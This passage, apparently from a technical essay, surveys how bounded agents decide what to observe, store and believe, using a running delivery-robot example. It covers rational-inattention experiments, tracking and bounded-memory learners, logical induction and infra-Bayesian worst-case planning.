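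In the second experiment, 52 subjects had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for rewards of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. They were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 75% for 95. This rise in accuracy is consistent with some cost of attention, and 81% of subjects showed no significant departure from the general theory. The rise also counts against a fixed capacity for this task, because a larger reward couldn't then increase accuracy. But a person with a fixed total capacity could still have shifted attention to the balls from something else.

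But accuracy rose with rewards far more slowly than it would if the cost of information were proportional to mutual information. At the cost per bit implied by being right 67% of the time for 5 points, a person should make about one mistake in 300 for 40 points and one in 700,000 for 95. Averaging over people exaggerates this gap, since a group of careful counters and pure guessers hardly responds to rewards at all. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than the theory predicts and only 8 a faster one. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, by Caplin and Dean, had already reported responses weaker than the theory predicts.

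The third experiment varied how likely each answer was before subjects looked. If someone is right 70% of the time when 47 and 53 red balls are equally likely, a cost proportional to mutual information implies that they should give the likelier answer without looking whenever it is at least 70% likely beforehand. The 54 subjects' choices shifted in the predicted direction, but they did not follow the rule closely. Depending on the odds, 27% to 35% of those who should not have looked always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have looked.

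### What should information cost?

The last experiment exposed a more basic problem. The number of red balls varied around 50, and 23 subjects had to say whether it was above 50. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each extra ball of distance from 50. Under a mutual-information cost, accuracy should have been the same for 51 red balls as for 60, because the reward for a correct answer was the same at any distance.

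Mutual information can't represent this difficulty because it depends only on probabilities. If an experimenter swapped the pictures for 51 and 60, the number of bits would stay the same, although the two tasks look very different. Similarly, a robot needs a better camera to tell an 80 cm gap from an 81 cm gap than to tell an open street from a wall.

In *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (2021), Hébert and Woodford propose an information cost that depends on which states are alike. They group the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and add up the cost of reducing uncertainty within each one. For example, 50 and 51 red balls form one neighbourhood, and 51 and 52 form the next. The cost within each neighbourhood grows roughly as the square of the difference between a person's responses to its two states. A sudden change in response between 50 and 51 has a high cost, while the same change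 spread over ten equal steps costs about a tenth as much. A person who limits this cost will be nearly certain far from the boundary and unsure close to it, as Dean and Neligh's subjects were.

Hébert and Woodford's earlier paper, *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, derives such costs from a process in which evidence arrives gradually. The same approach can justify using mutual information as the cost, so the derivation alone doesn't show which cost is right.

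Neighbourhoods don't explain why people respond so little to rewards, so Dean and Neligh combined them with two other changes. One raises mutual information to a power, so that the cost can rise more steeply. The other replaces Shannon's entropy with a broader family of uncertainty measures. They fitted each version to the second and fourth experiments together and scored it by the Bayesian information criterion, which rises with poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

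| Cost of information | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods | 1,690 |
| Neighbourhoods, with mutual information raised to a power | 670 |
| Neighbourhoods, with generalised entropy | 647 |

Both combined versions fit far better, but their parameters vary between experiments. The best-fitting power was 4.23 for the experiment on rewards, 0.94 for the one on distance, and 2.98 for both together. Because the formula needs such different settings for two tasks with the same coloured balls, it describes the data but isn't a law of attention. In the journal version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2023) still reject a cost proportional to mutual information and favour a more general one.

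Other researchers have proposed further costs, for example in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*. *The Cost of Information*, by Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz, considers constant marginal costs, where doing the same test twice costs twice as much. Mutual information lacks this property. A yes-or-no reading that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about an evenly balanced question, but a second one adds only 0.21, because it partly repeats the first. If the robot's cost is proportional to the bits it gains, the second reading costs less than half as much as the first, although it takes just as long.

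In these experiments, the number of bits is a poor guide to the effort people make to acquire them. Mutual information still measures what a channel can carry, and the data-rate theorem still gives the minimum data rate a controller needs.

### Variables that begin to matter

The robot with 1 bit is right to ignore the second delay as long as the variances stay at 16 and 1. Suppose roadworks raise the variance of the second delay from 1 to 25. The best use of 1 bit would now leave an error of 10 on each delay, or 20 in total. But the robot observes only the first delay, which hasn't changed, so it has no reason to start observing the second. Its total error is now 4 + 25 = 29, and will stay there however long it goes on observing the first delay.

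A customer who waits too long may complain, which could alert the robot, but only if it receives the complaint and connects it with the delay it ignores. If its mistakes produce no feedback or have many possible causes, the robot can keep making them indefinitely.

One remedy is to occasionally check things that don't seem worth checking. If the robot spent its bit on the second delay for one pair of deliveries in every hundred, its average error before the roadworks would rise by only about 0.11. After the roadworks, about half of these checks would give a reading more than three times as far from average as the robot normally expects. The robot would therefore usually notice the change after two or three checks, and could then reduce its average error by 9 per pair of deliveries. Each check looks like a waste if Howard's formula is applied only to the current pair of deliveries, because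 nearly all the check's value lies in later decisions.

A perfectly rational agent that knew variances could change would include such checks in its plan. In simpler models of rational inattention, the agent has no reason to check, because it is assumed to have correct beliefs about how much each variable varies. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the theory to explain why people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics, but neglecting an event because it is rare is a different mistake from failing to notice that it has become common.

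Arumugam and Van Roy's agent has the same weakness because they assume that the environment never changes. Once the agent is confident that an arm is poor, it rarely tries that arm again. If the arm later becomes the best one, the agent will rarely collect the evidence that could correct its outdated belief.

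## Observing and learning again instead of storing

A stored fact takes up memory and may go out of date without the agent noticing. An agent can avoid both problems by checking the world when it needs the fact instead of storing it. It can also keep a small model that fits present conditions and revise it as they change. Both methods replace storage with repeated observation, so they depend on how quickly and easily the agent can observe.

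### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to robots that build a detailed internal model of their surroundings and use it to plan. The website A History of AI quotes his slogan that the world is "its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central model. Several processes ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. For example, one process might stop a robot when something is close while another steers it towards open space. Neither process stores a map that could become outdated when someone moves a desk.

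A later review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all. His robots are good evidence that a machine can get around an office without a detailed map. But a delivery robot has to store an address that a customer gave once over the radio, because the address isn't visible anywhere in the street. It doesn't have to store whether it has made the delivery, because it can check whether the parcel is still in its hold.

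### Turning the piece instead of imagining it

People also use the world to save mental work, even when in a hurry. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) studied this in Tetris, a video game in which shapes made of four squares fall down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can move each shape left or right, rotate it by 90 degrees, or drop it, and scores by filling whole rows. An earlier paper on the game, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), used data from more than 30 people playing six games.

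Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keystroke to look for epistemic actions, physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. Pragmatic actions bring the player physically closer to the goal.

Players rotated the shapes more than they needed to. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 rotations on average if it arrives in a random orientation and the player turns it directly to its final one. The actual averages were higher for every type of shape. Players also made some rotations within a tenth of a second, before the shape was fully on the screen.

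Extra rotations could be mistakes or changes of mind, but two other findings are harder to explain that way. At first, only part of a falling shape is visible, and rotating it can reveal the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players rotated early more often when the visible part and its column left the shape uncertain than when the column was enough to identify it. They evidently responded to the column, though none reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

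In the other case, players moved a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count squares and check that it was in the right column. They did this before only about 1% of drops, but those drops were from much higher up, where the column is harder to judge by eye.

| Skill | Average drop (squares) | Average drop after a wall check (squares) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 13.2 | 19.0 |
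| Advanced | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| Expert | 15.7 | 20.1 |

A planner that treats physically identical positions as the same would never make this move, because the shape ends up where it started. Kirsh and Maglio therefore argue that a planner should track what the player knows as well as where the shape is.

Their best-known comparison, which puts a physical rotation at about 100 milliseconds and a mental one at 800 to 1,200, is less secure. The mental figure comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, and it seems to include the time to see the shapes and press a button. The average times in their graph range from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, for shapes that differed by 0 to 180 degrees. If the time grows in proportion to the angle, as they report, the mental rotation itself takes at most about 350 milliseconds per 90 degrees. They allow an extra 200 milliseconds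 for choosing the rotate key, which brings physical rotation to 300. So players may save little time by rotating the shape physically, although they also avoid holding an imagined shape in memory. Later studies have found conflicting results on whether players make more or fewer such moves as they improve.

### When looking again doesn't work

Kirsh and Maglio point out that rotating a piece in Tetris is worthwhile because the key always has the same immediate effect. Most facts are harder to observe. If the delivery robot has to drive three blocks to see whether a street is open, it should remember what it finds.

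How long the robot should remember whether the street is open depends on how fast the street changes. Suppose the street is open half the time and has a 5% chance of switching between open and closed each minute. A minute after the robot looks, its record is right 95% of the time and carries 0.71 bits about the street's current state. After ten minutes, the record is right 67% of the time and carries only 0.09 bits. It still takes one bit to store, and looking again would provide a full bit about the current state. The same loss occurs if the robot looks up the street on a server whose report is ten minutes old.

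An external record can also be too slow to read. If a radio link delivers 1,000 bits a second and the robot reaches the junction in two seconds, the robot can receive at most 2,000 bits from the server before it has to turn, even if the server holds billions.

The robot must also know which record to ask for, and picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits. An external record avoids this if it is somewhere the agent will find it anyway. In one of Kirsh and Maglio's examples, a person puts a key in a shoe as a reminder. They don't need to remember where the key is, because they will find it when they put the shoe on.

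### Tracking

An agent can also relearn its model instead of storing one that covers every situation. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, distinguish algorithms that converge on a fixed solution from those that track, which keep adjusting to whatever solution is best at the moment. They used a simple prediction task, the Black and White problem, to show that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even when the environment's rules stay the same, although it is often thought to be useful only when they change.

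The same thing can happen in traffic. Suppose a robot has to predict whether each street it enters will be clear. In light traffic 95% of streets are clear, and in heavy traffic 5% are. After each street, there is a 5% chance that the traffic switches from light to heavy or back. These rules never change. The robot's whole model is one number $p$, its estimate of the chance that the next street is clear, which it updates after each street by

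$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(y - p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the street was clear and 0 if it wasn't. The step size $\alpha$ determines how quickly the robot forgets. Over the long run half of all streets are clear, so the best fixed estimate is 0.5.

| Step size | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed at 0.5) | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.136 |

With a step size of 0.5, the robot makes less than half the squared error of the best fixed estimate. With a step size of 1, it remembers only the last street, so a single unusual street misleads it.

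Tracking works here because traffic tends to stay the same from one street to the next. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) calls this temporal coherence. If traffic were equally likely to be light or heavy on each street, regardless of the street before, a step size of 0.5 would raise the error to 0.333, which is worse than not learning.

Sutton and colleagues also found that tracking did better in a program that learned to play Go. The rules of Go are fixed, but the game has far too many positions for a small model to evaluate them all well. Tracking probably helps because positions close together in a game resemble each other, so the program can specialise in the current kind and relearn when the game moves on. In a third experiment, letting the algorithm tune its own step size greatly improved long-run performance on the Black and White problem but made little difference on a similar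 problem where converging worked best.

The comparison with a "fixed solution" depends on what counts as part of the solution. Suppose the traffic robot never learns, but always predicts an 86% chance of a clear street if the last one was clear and 14% if it wasn't. This rule needs one bit of memory, and its error is 0.117, almost as low as the best in the table. The tracking robot also follows a fixed rule, its update formula. It benefits from letting recent observations affect its predictions, whether one calls that learning or memory.

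### Leung's learner with a few memory states

Even when the fact to be learned never changes, a learner with little memory shouldn't settle on an answer for good. *Learning in a Small/Big World* shows this with a bounded learner with $M$ memory states for $N$ possibilities. In each period, the learner receives a noisy signal and guesses, but it never finds out whether its guesses are right. Before starting, it chooses the rules for moving between memory states that maximize its long-run average score.

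Suppose one of three routes, A, B or C, is permanently open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. Every day a robot hears a report that names the open route half the time and each closed route a quarter of the time. The robot would eventually always be right if it could count all the reports, but with only three memory states it might store the route named in the latest report and be right 50% of the time.

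The robot could do better by ignoring route C. Its memory states then mean "A", "unsure" and "B". Each report of A or B moves it one step towards that state, and reports of C have no effect. At either end, it also disregards most contrary reports, so it is rarely unsure. If A is open, reports of A are twice as common as reports of B. Moving from "A" to "B" takes two steps, both prompted by the less common report, so in the long run the robot spends about four times as long at "A" as at "B". It is right nearly 80% of the time if A or B is open and never if C is, which averages to 53%.

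Ignoring a route works better than storing the latest report only when the evidence is weak. Comparing Leung's formulas for the two methods shows that ignoring a route is better when the reports name the open route less than three times as often as each closed one. When they name it five times as often, storing the latest report is right 71% of the time and ignoring a route is right 64% of the time.

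The robot must still respond to some contrary reports. If it started out unsure and stayed at whichever end it reached first, a single report would decide its answer forever. It would be right only 67% of the time when A or B is open, instead of nearly 80%.

Leung calls a problem a small world when $N/M$ is small. In a small world, the learner can do almost as well as an ideal Bayesian, which updates its probabilities perfectly and eventually learns the truth. The proof gives each possibility its own chain of memory states. The learner moves outward along a chain when a signal supports that possibility, and moves back on only a fraction of the signals that support others. Its loss shrinks exponentially as the chains get longer:

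$$L < K\, r^{\lfloor (M-1)/N \rfloor}, \qquad r < 1$$

The constants $K$ and $r$ depend on the problem. With 1,000 memory states and three routes, each chain has 333 states. If the robot instead used its 1,000 states to store recent reports exactly, it could hold only the last six, because seven reports have 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 possible sequences.

In a big world, a learner's best strategy can be never to guess some of the possibilities, whatever signals it receives. Leung proves that such problems exist for any $N > 2$ and any $M \ge N$. The learner should ignore possibilities that are very unlikely, matter very little, or are very hard to tell apart from another. For any given problem, though, a learner with enough memory should not ignore any possibility.

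Two learners with the same initial beliefs and the same endless series of public signals can disagree forever if they have different amounts of memory. Leung compares ignoring some possibilities to known human biases. For example, an overconfident worker who never considers that their own ability might be low will keep blaming a teammate for the team's bad results. The model shows that such behaviour could be a good use of limited memory, but not that this is why people do it. It also assumes the learner has the best rules from the start, although Leung notes that finding them is generally intractable.

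### An agent that scores by continuing to adapt

In the route example, continued adjustment is worthwhile only because the robot's memory is limited. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, look for a setting where continued adjustment is worthwhile for every agent, however large. Their environment is the Game of Life grid, or any other unbounded collection of cells that follows a single local rule and can run any program.

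The agent is an automaton made of finitely many of these cells. Some hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state, and the environment's rule carries out the agent's updates and actions. If nothing outside the input cells can affect the internal state during one of the agent's steps, the input cells form a boundary between the agent and the rest of the environment. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the agent faces an ordinary partially observed environment.

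Because the agent is made of the same cells as its environment, its observations are also coarse and late. It can't read arbitrarily small parts of the environment, and the environment may take several steps for each step the agent takes.

They propose that such an agent should maximise interactivity, which they define with algorithmic complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. An agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

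$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent scores about zero if it always waits in an unchanging place, because its future is simple, or if it acts on coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that this score measures a capability for continual adaptation. One reason to doubt it is that an agent that endlessly repeats the same 1,000 random binary digits scores about 1,000 bits over its next 1,000 steps, yet hardly adapts to anything.

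Their first theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity. The lower bound comes from an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search for the best continuation. The upper bound holds for behaviour that the agent generates itself, and the proof treats all behaviour as the agent's own. Inputs are a problem because a tiny agent facing a sign that repeats 10,000 random digits would have a complex and predictable future without contributing to it.

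Because $K$ is uncomputable, learning agents use prediction error instead. Each agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the squared error that a frozen copy of the predictor would make over the next few steps, minus the squared error of the predictor that keeps learning. The agent scores well by seeking experiences that it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict.

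According to the second theorem, an agent that seeks this score does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero by definition. If its policy stops changing, the argument is that the predictor could eventually fit the resulting behaviour, leaving little to learn. This second claim is weaker, because a small predictor may never fit the behaviour of a fixed policy. The rules in the traffic example were also fixed, yet the tracking robot kept gaining from adjusting its estimate. More importantly, the theorem only concerns agents that pursue this score, so it doesn't show that a robot has to keep learning to deliver parcels.

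### Linear and ReLU networks

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks without any outside environment. The agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, from which its policy network computed the next one. A simple linear predictor learned to forecast these actions. At every step the agent:

1. simulated the next 10 actions its policy would produce
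2. measured how much better the learning predictor did on them than the frozen copy
3. adjusted its policy to widen that gap
4. took one action and updated the real predictor.

One experiment compared a policy network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are standard in deep learning, with a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear predictor could follow only briefly. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

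A stack of linear layers can represent the same functions as a single linear layer, provided that none of the layers is too narrow. The added depth must therefore have helped by affecting how the network changed during training. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the added depth let the network change faster.

The comparison doesn't show that linear networks are generally better at continual learning. The predictor was also linear, so it could probably learn a linear policy's actions more easily. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten simulated steps made them behave like networks with up to forty layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

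One advantage of leaving out the environment is that the difficulty comes entirely from the agent's own learning, not from changes an experimenter designed. But this also removes most of what makes bounded information a problem, because nothing happens out of the agent's sight and it has no task besides the score. The experiment tests whether a network can keep adapting, but not whether it can pick out what matters from a world it mostly can't see. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity as an extra reward in ordinary environments to encourage exploration. The agent would then need either a learned model of its environment or a way to estimate interactivity directly.

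## Reasoning when every available model is false

The robot that tracked traffic with a single number predicted well, although no value of that number fully described the traffic. Most guarantees for learning agents don't cover this case because they assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. An embedded agent usually can't satisfy this assumption because it can't hold a full description of its world.

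### Why the truth is usually missing

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of hypotheses wide enough to include an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. They also point out that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions, so a designer can't count on a rough hypothesis being close enough. For example, a model of a robot's wheels that works on dry pavement may be useless on ice.

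Other agents make the assumption harder to satisfy. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. To do well against every strategy in the class, Alice may need a strategy that is too complicated to belong to it, which would make Bob's assumption about her false. Making the class bigger doesn't obviously help, because the strategy needed to do well against the bigger class may fall outside it too.

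The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that avoids this. Demski and Garrabrant describe a very general solution that uses reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device, and they answer at random when any definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents built this way need unlimited processing power, and Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open.

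### What Bayesian updating still guarantees

A Bayesian agent keeps a useful guarantee even if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose the agent predicts each observation by averaging its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Its log loss on an observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so an event it considered 50% likely adds 1 bit. If $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to the whole sequence of observations $e$, the agent gives that sequence the probability

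$$P(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(e) \;\geq\; \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{agent's total loss} \;\leq\; \text{total loss of } h + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

A hypothesis $h$ with a prior of 1/8 can therefore beat the agent by at most 3 bits in total, however many predictions the agent makes. The proof does not require $h$ to be true.

The same argument applies to AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Its prior is equivalent to running a universal computer on a program chosen by coin tosses, so a predictor whose program is 1,000 bits long can beat it by at most about 1,000 bits. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI doesn't have to assume the world is computable, because it predicts about as well as any computable predictor in any world.

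They also note that nobody has proved anything comparable about AIXI's actions without assuming realizability. One reason to expect trouble is that the bound limits log loss, regardless of how much damage a bad prediction causes. If the robot assigns a 1/8 chance to the lifting bridge being up, and drives into the river because it is up, its log loss is only 3 bits.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

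The bound also says nothing about whether the agent's beliefs settle down. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and has only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. It starts with equal confidence in each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

$$\text{odds for 60\%} = 1.5^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

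The log odds move up or down by 0.58 bits with equal probability on every toss. This is a symmetric random walk, which wanders further and further from zero but always comes back eventually. The agent becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, loses its certainty, becomes nearly certain of the other, and repeats this forever.

It is also in doubt less and less often. The chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of its false hypotheses is 27% after 100 tosses, 91% after 10,000 and 99% after a million.

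Learning makes this agent's predictions worse. Before the first toss, its two hypotheses average to a 50% chance of heads, which is exactly right. Once it is nearly sure of either hypothesis, its log loss is about 0.03 bits per toss higher than if it had ignored all the evidence.

The endless swings depend on an exact tie. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the 60% hypothesis would have about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 tosses, and would eventually stay ahead. Exact ties must be rare, but a near tie can keep an agent switching between hypotheses for thousands of observations.

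### Settling on the wrong answer

Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, as when the coin watcher says 60% and heads comes up half the time. Its estimates of averages and of hidden variables may be poor, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

An agent's estimate of an average can be wrong even after its beliefs settle. Suppose the lifting bridge jams on 1% of the robot's crossings and each jam delays it by 1,000 minutes, so the average delay is 10 minutes per crossing. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge jams on 0.1% of crossings or on 10%. Each clear crossing favours 0.1% by 0.15 bits, and each jam favours 10% by 6.6 bits. In a typical hundred crossings, the 99 clear ones provide about 15 bits for 0.1% and the one jam provides 6.6 bits for 10%, so the robot becomes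 sure of 0.1%.

An agent can predict well by log loss and still be badly wrong about the one quantity it needs. Suppose each crossing has a 1% chance of a 1,000-minute jam, but the agent puts the chance at 0.1%. It then expects an average delay of 1 minute instead of 10, and rejects a 5-minute detour that it should take. Yet its log loss is only 0.02 bits per crossing worse than that of an agent that knows the true chance. If each jam lasted 100,000 minutes, the estimated average delay would be wrong by 900 minutes instead of 9, but the log loss would be the same.

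### Uncomputed consequences

An agent may also have the truth among its hypotheses but be unable to work out what follows from it, a problem called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from uncertainty about unobserved facts, using the example of a computer whose program is known. If the program's output depends on a coin toss that someone didn't see, they have to look at the coin to learn the output. But if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can work out the answer without any new observation.

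Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical consequences. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Logical uncertainty also interferes with ordinary learning. If a robot has a correct theory of when the bridge lifts, but needs an hour to compute each forecast, it can't immediately tell how strongly this morning's observation supports the theory.

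Demski and Garrabrant explain why a Bayesian can't reason about mathematics simply by putting a prior on mathematical statements and updating it on each new proof. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, so a computable agent that has a true theory but not all its consequences is in the same position as one whose models are all false. Its beliefs can swing wildly as it learns more true theorems, much like the coin watcher's.

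### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a belief of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. A trader is a trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its market.

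This condition has many consequences. For example, if a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back, even without knowing what the statement means. A market that kept setting such prices would lose without limit, so a logical inductor has to stop setting them.

The same reasoning shows that the inductor can outpace the theorem prover. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The prover can confirm it for each input only by running the program, which takes longer and longer. If the inductor kept assigning these statements probabilities well below 1, a trader could buy shares in them cheaply and wait for the proofs. The inductor must therefore learn to assign the $n$th statement a probability close to 1 by day $n$, however long its proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues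 compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

Late digits of π behave much like a fair coin. An agent that priced "this digit is even" at 40 cents would lose an average of 10 cents per share to a trader who kept buying, and at 60 cents it would lose as much to one who kept selling. If the digits look random to every quick trader, a logical inductor's price must approach 50 cents, so the inductor avoids the coin watcher's swings.

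Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, extend this to programs that never stop. No algorithm can recognise all such programs. But given an easily generated list of them, a logical inductor learns not to expect the $n$th program to stop within any time limit computable from $n$, even when there is no proof that the program runs forever.

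Their algorithm for building a logical inductor works in daily rounds:

1. It combines the first $n$ traders on a list of all quick traders into one firm, with a limit on how much each can lose and less money for those further down the list.
2. It searches through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.
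3. It adopts those prices as its beliefs.

The firm's total winnings never reach $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so none can.

Suitable prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to them. Without this rule, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" would have no workable price. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents, since the sentence would be true, and sell at any price of 50 cents or more. Smooth traders buy less as the price nears 50 cents, so buying and selling balance at some price, and a logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents.

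Logical induction doesn't require realizability because no trader has to describe the world. Each trader only has to exploit a flaw in the current prices, and the market combines their corrections. But nearly all its guarantees are about the distant future. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give the time the inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement, because such a function could be used to determine which statements are provable. They call the running time "abysmal", and the algorithm can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, so a robot that needs a prediction by noon of whether the bridge will be up can't use it. Logical induction is useful as a standard that practical methods might approximate, much as AIXI is for prediction.

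### Planning for the worst case in a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, deals with missing hypotheses by letting each hypothesis describe the environment only partially. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what follows each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) without specifying which of them applies. Kosoy introduced a version for repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

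Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it are harder to predict and may react to what it did yesterday, so the robot's hypothesis gives only a range of probabilities for their behaviour. The hypothesis is true as long as people stay within that range, so the robot can have a true hypothesis without a full model of anyone.

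The agent rates each action by the worst distribution in the set and picks the action with the best rating. For a hypothesis $M$, where $M(a)$ is the set of distributions for action $a$ and $r$ is the reward, the value it can guarantee is

$$V_M = \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the fair coin lands heads. When the Bayesian coin watcher is nearly sure that the chance of heads is 60%, an opponent who knows its beliefs can sell it tickets for 59 cents. When it is nearly sure the chance is 40%, the opponent can buy tickets from it for 41 cents. The watcher loses an average of 9 cents per ticket either way. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis is that the chance is somewhere between 40% and 60% refuses both trades, because it might lose on either. But it also refuses to buy tickets at 45 cents, even though buying would gain it an average of 5 cents per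 ticket.

Caution can waste far more time than that. If the robot's only hypothesis is that the bridge jams on between 0.1% and 10% of crossings, it plans for the worst case of 10%, which means an average delay of 100 minutes. It will therefore take a 90-minute detour even though the true average delay at the bridge is 10 minutes.

An agent with several hypotheses can learn to be less cautious. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret against $T\,V_M$, the total reward it could have guaranteed over $T$ rounds if it had known from the start that hypothesis $M$ was true. Often several hypotheses are true at once, such as "between 0.1% and 10%" and "between 0.5% and 2%". An agent with low regret against every hypothesis will, on average, earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

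This standard is easier to meet than that of agnostic learning, the usual alternative to realizability. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the environment and asks the agent to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. In reinforcement learning, it usually needs an impractical amount of data. For two types of infra-Bayesian problem, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They don't provide an efficient algorithm.

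Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case. The agent picks a point in a ball, such as a combination of speed and steering, and observes an outcome in another ball. Reward depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, and an adversary controls whatever the equations don't determine. For example, an equation might fix the sum of a robot's delay and battery use at each speed without fixing how the sum divides between them.

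The algorithm keeps a growing region of average outcomes it has found possible. It plays the action with the best worst-case score, where outcomes outside the region count as less threatening the further out they lie. It repeats that action until the average outcome is strong enough evidence that the region is too small, then enlarges the region and chooses again. It needs only about $\log T$ enlargements, and it never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

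The result doesn't extend far. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general polytope (a flat-sided shape). NP-hard means that an efficient algorithm for the problem would also solve a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard. Planning for the worst case reduces what an agent must know, but a small agent may not have enough computing power to do it.

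Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their regret bound from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt{T}$, and they used language models to draft the proofs in the appendix. The work is days old, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

### Updating a set without changing one's mind

An agent that plans for the worst case needs a special update rule. Suppose a robot faces three gates, exactly one of which is open. Gate A is open a third of the time, and either B or C is open the rest of the time, in unknown proportions. If C is open, the robot passes through it automatically. Otherwise, it sees that C is shut and must choose between A and B.

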